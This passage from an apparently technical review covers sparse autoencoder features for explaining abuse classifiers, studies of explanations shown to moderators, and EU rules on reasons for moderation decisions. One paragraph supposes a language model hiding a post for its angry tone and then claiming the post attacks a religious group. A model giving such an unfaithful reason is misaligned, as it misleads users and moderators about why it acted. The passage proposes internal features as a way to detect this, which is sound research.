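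The penalty matters because the remaining features can overlap with the rejected ones. Suppose a rejected feature has the direction (1, 0) and a remaining feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The output of a probe with weights (1, 0) still rises by 0.6 for every unit of the remaining feature, so the probe can recover some of the unwanted information. The penalty is 1 for those weights and 0 for weights (0, 1), which still let the probe use the part of the remaining feature that doesn't overlap.

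Wu and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of chatbot conversations and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user requests from another source:

| | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.0% | 66.6% |
| Best rival method | 44.8% | 69.6% |
| Features removed, no penalty | 40.8% | not reported |
| Features removed, with penalty | 50.4% | 75.6% |

Removing the features without the penalty brought no improvement. SHIFT also removes features and retrains, but it succeeded on Bias in Bios. The difference may be that a few features captured most of the gender information in those biographies, whereas information irrelevant to toxicity is too broad a category to remove completely.

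However, the F1 scores are too high to be consistent with the paper's other figures. The paper describes them as scores for the toxic class and reports that 7.33% of the requests are toxic. At that rate, a detector with an accuracy of 75.6% can have an F1 score of at most about 38% on the toxic class, so either the score or the share of toxic requests must have been calculated in some other way. The benefit is probably real, because accuracy also improved and the method outperformed the other methods at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer and at diagnosing diseases, but it is unclear how much the method helps on toxic requests.

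### Correcting over-reliance on anger

An anger feature doesn't fit neatly into any of these methods. In SHIFT, a person has to label each feature relevant or irrelevant, with no option for one that is relevant but over-used. Wu and colleagues use a stricter rule. GPT-4o-mini rates each feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and the method penalises every feature with a clear meaning that isn't rated "Yes". An anger feature rated "Probably" would be penalised just like a feature for the word "According".

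In the earlier example, the invented detector gave a score of 1.0 and a probability of 0.73 to the angry post about the clinic that turned away a Sikh patient. Suppose another user posts, "I'm furious with you. Log off now or I'll come and find you." This post has the same anger activation, 3.0, and a threat feature that adds 0.8, for a total score of 1.2. The forum hides posts with a probability above 0.5.

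| Correction | Clinic complaint | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Remove the anger feature | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Halve the weight of anger, from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Change the weight of reported injustice from −0.3 to −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Removing the anger feature makes both the complaint and the threat visible, while halving its weight leaves both hidden. The posts contain equal amounts of anger, so changing the feature's weight moves their scores equally, and only weights between 0.20 and 0.27 would put them on opposite sides of the threshold. Giving more weight to the feature for reports of injustice separates the posts easily because it is active in only one of them.

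Re-weighting can therefore mean strengthening the features that put anger in context, as well as weakening the anger feature. Shu and colleagues' learned multipliers for emotion features are one way to do this without retraining the whole model. A penalty like the one Kennedy and colleagues used could also lower the anger feature's average importance while still letting the classifier use it in combination with a threat. The penalty would have to be weak because it pushes importance toward zero, which is right for a group's name but too low for anger.

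None of this works if the model has no feature that distinguishes anger at an injustice from anger at another user. The developer then needs new training examples and may have to retrain more than the final layer. Dixon and colleagues had success adding harmless passages about identity groups, and Ravuru and Srivastava gained more from retraining on balanced examples than from erasing cues. For anger, the new examples should include furious complaints labelled harmless and furious threats labelled abusive, along with calm versions of both. If the developer added only the complaints, the classifier could learn to treat anger as a sign that a post is harmless.

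## Comparisons with simpler methods, and the reliability of features

Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a linear probe, and deleting a few words corrected the biography classifier about as well as SHIFT did. An SAE is therefore worth training only if its features classify text better than simpler methods do, or reveal something about a classifier that simpler methods miss. To reveal anything, the features must also be reliable. For example, a feature named "anger" should be active on most angry posts and on little else.

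### Classifying with SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that SAE features do classify better. They used ready-made SAEs for three versions of Google's Gemma 2. Their tasks included spotting toxic posts in five languages, unsafe instructions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. For each text, they added up every feature's activity over all the tokens and recorded only whether the total was above 1:

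$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t f_i(x_t) > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression predicted the label from SAE features coded as ones and zeros. One comparison classifier used weighted word counts, and another used the model's activations at the last token. The classifier using SAE features reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) above 0.8 and often beat both.

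The size of the advantage is unclear. For toxicity, the paper reports F1 scores of 0.85–0.90 for SAE features and 0.80–0.85 for plain activations. But its appendix lists toxicity scores for twelve combinations of model, layer and language setting, and both methods average 0.769 across them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test and found no advantage for sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each dataset they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on a language model's activations at the last token. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers.

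They then tested whether a developer would benefit from having SAE probes as an additional option. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when up to 95% of the examples had the same label. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

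Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that used new kinds of jailbreak. They had expected a probe on a few interpretable SAE features to be less likely to pick up spurious cues than one on all the activations. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, also found that simple baselines outperform SAEs, though Gallifant and colleagues note that the doubts it raises mainly concern steering, which means changing what a model writes.

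### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason is a difference in inputs. Gallifant and colleagues took SAE features from every token but plain activations from just the last one, so only the SAE classifier had direct access to an insult in the middle of a post.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens, they won on 19.6%. The researchers then let the plain probe read every token too, using the score

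$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_u \exp(x_u \cdot q)}$$

The probe learns both vectors during training. The vector *v* measures the evidence for the label at each token, and *q* sets how much each token counts. In the landlord post, a suitable *q* could put most of the weight on "disgusting" wherever it appeared. When this probe was among the options, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%.

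Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline could also explain the slight advantage of Anthropic's feature-based bioweapons classifiers, although Bricken and colleagues themselves called raw activations a strong baseline. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that promising SAE results in their own research kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

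Gallifant and colleagues suggest instead that the task and the method of selecting features explain the disagreement. They used every feature, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128, which could account for some of the difference. Gallifant and colleagues justify using every feature by its "superior peak performance", but they also report that a small selection of features had a higher average and varied less. A developer can't know in advance which configuration will perform best, and choosing one by its test score favours whichever method has more configurations to try. The validation step in the larger study prevents this.

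The evidence therefore favours plain probes for producing labels, but it is less informative about explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so a feature can be correct even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Finding faults in a dataset

SAE features did help Kantamneni and colleagues find problems in their data. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a text came from a person or from ChatGPT. A single feature ranked a text of one kind above a text of the other 82% of the time, yet it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a detector trained on this data could score well by checking the last character.

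Another feature, active on ungrammatical text, helped uncover faulty labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many sentences that were labeled grammatical but activated the feature did contain errors. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check it, the disagreement was only 13%, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.

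Logistic regression led to the same discovery in both cases. When the researchers ran the classifier that separates human from AI text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation. The logistic regression for CoLA also disagreed with the labels on sentences that were mostly ungrammatical.

The CoLA feature had one apparent advantage over logistic regression, which was that it agreed with the language models considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences. But the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. For example, if it were 30 points better on the mislabelled quarter, it would be 10 points worse on the rest. A single feature can't learn to reproduce as many bad labels as a full probe can, which makes it useful for finding them, but it also misses more of the real pattern.

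SAEs still have two practical advantages for this kind of search. Websites such as Neuronpedia already provide examples and descriptions for many features, so a developer doesn't have to collect them. An SAE can also list punctuation, topic and tone separately, which is useful only if the features' labels are accurate, while a logistic regression gives one direction that combines everything it uses.

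### How features get their names

The features of an SAE are numbered but have no names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common way to name them. They show a language model up to 15 passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a short description. To test the description, they give it to another copy of the model with 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The copy predicts which passages activate the feature, and the description's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

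Automatic descriptions of features can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that could pick out Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other descriptions may be accurate but irrelevant. A feature for strings of numbers ranked headlines from Barack Obama's presidency above others 78% of the time, presumably because of a coincidence in the data.

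Even a high score leaves room for serious error, because the test contains as many active passages as inactive ones. Suppose the description is "anger", and the predictions are correct for 45 of the 50 active passages and 49 of the 50 inactive ones. The score is 94%. Now suppose that the feature is active in 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts and that the same rates apply:

| | Fits "anger" | Doesn't fit | Total |
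|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The feature's precision, the share of its active posts that are angry, is 90%. Its recall, the share of angry posts that activate it, is 90 out of 288, or 31%. A feature can therefore score very well and still miss more than two thirds of the angry posts. The DeepMind team notes that features which seem interpretable have many false negatives, and lists this among the known problems with SAEs.

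Random passages are also easy to reject because few contain strong emotion of any kind. A test on them therefore can't distinguish an anger feature from one that responds to disgust, swearing or excitement. A developer who wants to explain abuse flags should test the feature's name on posts that people have marked as angry, disgusted, profane or calm, and report precision and recall separately.

### What a misleading name does to a diagnosis

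Low recall makes a cause of error look smaller than it is. Imagine that an abuse detector flags 30% of harmless angry posts and 5% of harmless calm ones. The developer doesn't know which posts are angry and relies on an "anger" feature with a recall of 30% and a precision of 75%. If the feature's mistakes have nothing to do with which posts the detector flags, the counts for 1,000 harmless posts are:

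| Harmless posts | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really angry | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Really calm | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| "Anger" feature active | 80 | 19 | 24% |
| "Anger" feature inactive | 920 | 81 | 8.8% |

Angry posts account for 60 of the 100 false alarms, but the feature is active in only 19 of them. Anger multiplies the risk of a false alarm by six, while the estimate based on the feature is a factor of 2.7. The developer might decide that anger is a minor problem and look for another cause. Switching the feature off could correct at most 19 of the false alarms.

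The distortion is worse when the feature's recall differs between groups. Suppose two groups each have 30 angry posts wrongly flagged, but the feature is active on 60% of angry posts in the first group's dialect and only 20% in the second's. It will then be active on 18 of the first group's false alarms and 6 of the second's. The developer will wrongly conclude that anger explains fewer of the errors affecting the second group.

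A feature's reliability can depend on the language of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that detected the phrase "living room". In English, it ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. On French translations of the texts, the figure fell to 64%, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 most useful features for detecting toxicity in different languages and often found little overlap, equivalent to about two to eight shared features, so a list of features that explains why a classifier flags English posts may not explain well why it flags Russian ones.

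### Features that disappear in a paraphrase

A feature can also miss a concept because of how the SAE chooses which features to activate. TopK SAEs, such as the one that Kerrigan and colleagues trained on the news classifier, score every feature for each token and keep only the *k* highest. Suppose *k* is 3 and the highest scores are 5.0, 4.2, 3.1 and 3.0. Only the first three features are active. If a slight rewording lowers the third score to 2.9, the fourth feature replaces the third, although the model's activations have hardly changed.

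Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of loss occurs. For each feature *i*, they estimated the probability that it stays active when a text *x* that activates it becomes a paraphrase *x′*:

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P\left(A_i(x') = 1\right)$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if the feature is active on *x* and 0 if it isn't. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three sizes and three values of *k*. For common features in the settings they compared, the probability was at least 0.95. For rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of the activation vectors, it depended strongly on *k*:

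| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *k* | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Probability that a rare feature stays active | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of features in the SAE | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Probability that a rare feature stays active | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

With *k* at 128, a rare feature had an even chance of disappearing. But the larger *k* also lowered the SAE's reconstruction error, so a developer who chose an SAE by that measure would get less stable rare features. In the largest SAE, features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

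Some of these losses are harmless, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. A feature that barely ranked high enough to be active also probably contributes little to a score, so losing it matters less for attributing a single decision than for an error search that counts every active feature equally. But the features at risk are the ones a developer would need to study a small religious group or an unusual kind of complaint. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training SAEs to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors in paraphrases. This raised the probability for rare features by about nine percentage points.

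### Comparing SAEs with random features

Stable features with good names could still fail to match the concepts the model uses. Nobody knows the full list of those concepts for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the TopK type recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

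The researchers then used real activations from Gemma 2 2B to compare trained SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random. One version, which kept every feature's direction close to a random starting point, did nearly as well as a fully trained SAE on the naming test (0.88 against 0.90). It also matched the trained SAE at editing facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

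That conclusion is sound, but "close to random" is a looser limit than it sounds. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between a feature's direction *v* and its random start *r*. If *u* is a useful direction at right angles to *r*, and both have length 1, the SAE could learn

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to the useful direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The features in this version could therefore learn a great deal.

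Stricter versions did worse. With the directions completely fixed, the SAE accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained one, and its score for editing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. The naming test depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the directions are fixed. With the encoder fixed at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on the naming test. A high naming score therefore doesn't prove that an SAE is good, though most features with random activation patterns don't get one.

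Trained SAEs did little better than random ones on a test that picks the single feature that best identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Trained SAEs and SAEs with completely random directions both reached 70% accuracy, and SAEs with random encoders reached 65%. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so some would match almost any concept by chance, as in the search for features with high error rates. Finding one feature that correlates with anger is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated anger.

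The list of features also depends on which SAE a developer trains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs of different sizes give different features, so there is no single correct list. A developer might trace the flag on the landlord post to "anger" with one SAE, and to "anger at officials" and "housing disputes" with a larger one. Both explanations could describe the activations accurately, but the person who wrote the post would get different reasons for the same decision. A developer can reduce this risk by training several SAEs and reporting only the causes that appear in all of them.

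### Returning to single neurons

Some researchers now argue that SAEs are unnecessary. They study the neurons inside a model's layers instead. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to a token's activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that earlier researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that begin by detecting one idea and come to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

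Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, have one main function if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. About another 7% have two related functions. These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one function.

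Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. A language model that read a neuron's description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that activated the neuron. As in the naming test for SAEs, random text is easy to reject, which weakens this result. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

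In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention "John". A description based only on activating texts can therefore miss what a neuron adds to the output, and the same could be true of an SAE feature.

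The main benefit of using neurons to explain a classifier's decision is that they are part of the classifier. Two auditors of the same model would study the same neurons but might train different SAEs. Using neurons also avoids the unexplained remainder left by an SAE's imperfect reconstruction. An auditor can calculate a neuron's direct contribution to the score by multiplying its activation by its weight, as with an SAE feature, though this ignores the rescaling that many models apply before the final layer. The neuron can also affect the score indirectly through later layers, and attention heads make separate contributions.

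An explanation might need many neurons, though. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A single abuse label probably depends on fewer, since those neurons support every prediction the model might make. Nobody could review even a small fraction of that number by hand, so a developer would have to group the neurons or have a language model read them. The developer would then need to check the groups' names and recall, as with SAE features.

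Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Such neurons could help a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue but has no labelled data to train a probe.

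Marks and colleagues made the only direct comparison between neurons and SAE features in correcting a biased classifier, using the biographies, and SAE features worked better. But that classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small model from 2023, and Cammarata's claims are about models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the experiment on a current model, with word deletion as a third method, would be a better test than another estimate of how many neurons have a single function.

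## Feature explanations for moderators, users and regulators

A reliable, well-named feature is useful only if somebody can act on it. A moderator has to decide quickly whether a post breaks a rule. The author of a hidden post wants to know whether to appeal, and a regulator wants to know whether the platform treats people lawfully. Researchers have tested explanations on people for years, but most of those explanations consisted of highlighted words.

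### Explanations beside a recommended label

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two were to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and the third used questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, most workers saw a classifier's label and its confidence for each of 50 reviews. Some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the label. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text, identified these words. The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as a person working alone.

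On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% when they saw the classifier's label and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights. The highlights did not improve overall accuracy. They made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

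Seven of the classifier's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so low confidence was already a good warning sign. To improve on that, an explanation would have to help people distinguish those seven mistakes from the 18 correct labels in the same group.

*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) suggests that explanations written by language models can also sway people. People who labelled texts with a model's help agreed with its labels more often when they saw its explanations.

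Professional moderators may be harder to sway because they know the rules well. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 of Snapchat's moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had tags on the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

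The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. The text of the rule saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even on posts where the researchers deliberately gave a wrong explanation.

The tags came from human annotations because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%. The experiment therefore measured the effect of good explanations, and a real model's explanations would probably help less. The tags also described the post rather than a classifier's reasons for flagging it. A highlight from a disgust feature might look similar on screen, but it would not show the moderator which element of the rule the word satisfies.

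### SAE features in a moderation task

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing SAE features on people making moderation decisions. In the study, 232 people judged whether 28 conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and the majority view of a large panel counted as correct. Participants always saw the judgement of one demographic group from that panel. For some conversations, they also saw a model's prediction or a list of signals, which are short descriptions of relevant properties of the conversation.

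One set of signals came from HypotheSAEs, a method that turns SAE features into plain-language hypotheses. Another came from a language model the researchers trained for this purpose.

| Help in addition to the group's judgement | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Signals from SAE features | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| A model's direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
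| Signals from the trained language model | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The SAE signals did not help, but the comparison does not show that SAE features can't, because the two methods were selecting for different things. The researchers rewarded the language model for finding signals that added to the group's judgement, while HypotheSAEs selects anything that predicts toxicity, including things the group has already taken into account. Whichever method it uses, a tool for moderators should probably point out what they are likely to miss.

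These signals also described the conversations rather than the workings of a classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a moderator would make better decisions after learning that a detector had responded to anger.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

An explanation might also help people understand a classifier well enough to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students, who completed 39 tests and gave more than 2,100 responses. In one kind of test, students studied examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new examples included as many wrong outputs as right ones, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

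Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted a film review classifier's output 63% of the time. The five explanation methods changed this accuracy by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of at least 9 points. LIME did raise accuracy by 11 points on a table of income data. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them foresee the effect of editing an input.

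Two of the methods used the model's activations, but neither named an internal feature. One showed the most similar stored example, and the other showed a series of small edits that would change the label. Showing stored examples improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points, averaged over text and tables. This was one of two significant results in twenty comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance.

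Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, did test features inside a classifier. They built a classifier that learns 20 concepts and computes its label as a weighted sum of their activations. During training, a language model checks whether each concept is easy to describe, and its feedback adjusts the concepts. The researchers then asked 24 people to predict the classifier's outputs:

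| Explanation shown | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concepts found in a finished model's activations | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Concepts from the new classifier | 98.3% | 86.7% |

These gains look much larger than those in the 2020 study, but the test was easier because people saw the explanation for the same text whose label they had to predict. If the explanation highlights a phrase about delicious beer, even someone who has learned nothing about the classifier can easily predict the label. Hase and Bansal had kept the explained examples separate from the test examples for this reason.

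A second test in the same paper avoids that problem. People saw four pieces of text, three of which shared a concept, and picked the odd one out. They were right 70% to 90% of the time with the new classifier's concepts, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that people can recognise what texts sharing such a concept have in common, but it doesn't show that they can use the concept to judge a decision.

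Because experiments on people are expensive, some researchers use language models in their place. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that this can be misleading. The language models often predicted a classifier's labels well without seeing any explanation, because they could solve the task themselves. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another method's concept was about professors and scholarship. The language model predicted equally well with either concept.

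When codes replaced the label names, the best "explanation" simply revealed which code stood for which label. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. That is encouraging for abuse detection, where the difficult cases also depend on fine distinctions, but it doesn't replace asking moderators whether the explanations help them.

People have also explored SAE features in small usability studies, including the pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues and the *ConceptViz* (2025) study with 12 computer science students. None of these studies gave moderators, or people whose posts a platform had hidden, an explanation based on the internal features of the classifier responsible.

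### Moderation in 2026

The systems that need explaining are changing. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced plans to use more advanced AI models for moderation. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a *Guardian* report from November in which Meta employees called the result "a mess". They said the new systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Some human teams had shrunk by half, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

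Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. It added that people can appeal. Both accounts could be true, because the staff described particular failures and Meta gave averages, which can improve while some users fare worse. If human reviewers made 80 mistakes on one group's posts and 20 on another's, and an AI system made 55 and 32, the total would fall by 13% while the second group's mistakes rose by 60%. Meta's figures also don't include how many mistakes there were to begin with.

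Human review is still feasible on a large scale. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* models a system in which AI ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they attract in their first ten minutes, and people review the highest-ranked tweets first. About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, though Arabic would need at least ten times as many. Preventing most of the engagement with hate would cost less than the maximum regulatory fines.

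Language models can also help reviewers by writing explanations. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that decide easy cases automatically and give reasons to human experts in hard ones. One of them, LLM-Mod, points reviewers to the relevant clauses of a community's rules.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is studying the use of language models in content moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations for users among the possible benefits, and bias, invented output and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language among the risks. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system. It has asked the public how companies should explain decisions to users, handle appeals, and test and audit these models.

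The reason a language model writes for its decision may differ from what caused the decision. For example, the model could hide a post because of its angry tone and then write that the post attacks a religious group. Moderators who check only whether the reason sounds plausible may not notice the difference. Researchers could use internal features to test whether the decision depends on the property named in the reason.

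### What European law requires

The main duty to give reasons comes from Article 17 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act. If a company removes or hides a post or suspends an account because content is illegal or breaks the company's terms, it must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or term and explain why the content breaks it. It must also describe the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated means, and explain how to challenge the decision.

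These reasons must be precise enough for the author to appeal effectively. Article 17 doesn't expressly require the company to explain how an automated system computed its result. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must accept complaints for at least six months and can't decide them by automated means alone.

The law also affects how people report posts. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studies whether language models can help users report illegal content under the Act. It rates how well a report explains its reason, and gives the top score to explanations that are comprehensive, persuasive and legally sound. Someone could write such an explanation without knowing anything about the classifier.

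The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the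 information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

Whether this right covers moderation depends on the case. Hiding one forum post may not affect the user significantly enough, but suspending an account that someone needs for work more plausibly would. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied these rules to X, which had automatically restricted the visibility of a user's account.

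Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision. It covers only significant decisions based on certain systems that the Act lists as high-risk. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the latest.

The delay matters little for moderation, because moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so an abuse detector doesn't become high-risk merely because it has an anger feature that responds to text. A tool that an employer uses to monitor staff messages could be high-risk, because the list covers monitoring at work.

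### A cause is not a justification

Suppose the forum tells the person who wrote the earlier post about the clinic that it hid the post because an anger feature was active. The explanation is accurate, since the post would have stayed up without the feature. But the forum has no rule against anger. The explanation gives a cause of the decision without identifying the rule that the post broke, so it doesn't satisfy Article 17.

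A justification would have to be a claim such as "the post insults people because of their religion", which anyone can see is false by reading the post. But the post's author can't dispute that an anger feature was active, and has no reason to, because the post was angry.

Knowing the cause may still help the author's appeal. The mention of a religious group was also necessary for the flag, so an author who learned this could reasonably argue that the forum had discriminated. The forum has little incentive to volunteer such an explanation.

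However, a decision with a bad cause can still be correct. A detector might flag the post "Sikhs are vermin, and I'm sick of them" mainly because of its anger, but the forum would still be justified in hiding it. Someone reviewing an appeal should therefore judge the post against the rule, and use what triggered the flag to evaluate the detector.

Feature explanations fit the GDPR better, because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". A plausible reason that had no influence on the decision wouldn't meet that standard, nor would a list of features and weights that most people couldn't understand. An explanation such as "Your post would have stayed up if it had not mentioned a religious group" is easier to understand and close to what the Court suggested. To support that claim, the forum should edit the post and run the detector again rather than ablate the feature, because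 ablation changes a number inside the model and the Court was referring to changes in the person's data.

Asking users whether an explanation seems fair can't replace these tests, because a convincing false reason might also make a decision seem fair. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which users who learned why a platform removed their post were more likely to think the decision fair. Explanations from bots guided users' later behaviour about as well as those from human administrators.

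### Checking an explanation from outside

A forum that buys its moderation from another company usually has no access to the model's activations. The forum and its users can edit a post and see how the score changes, but they cannot check claims about the model's internal features.

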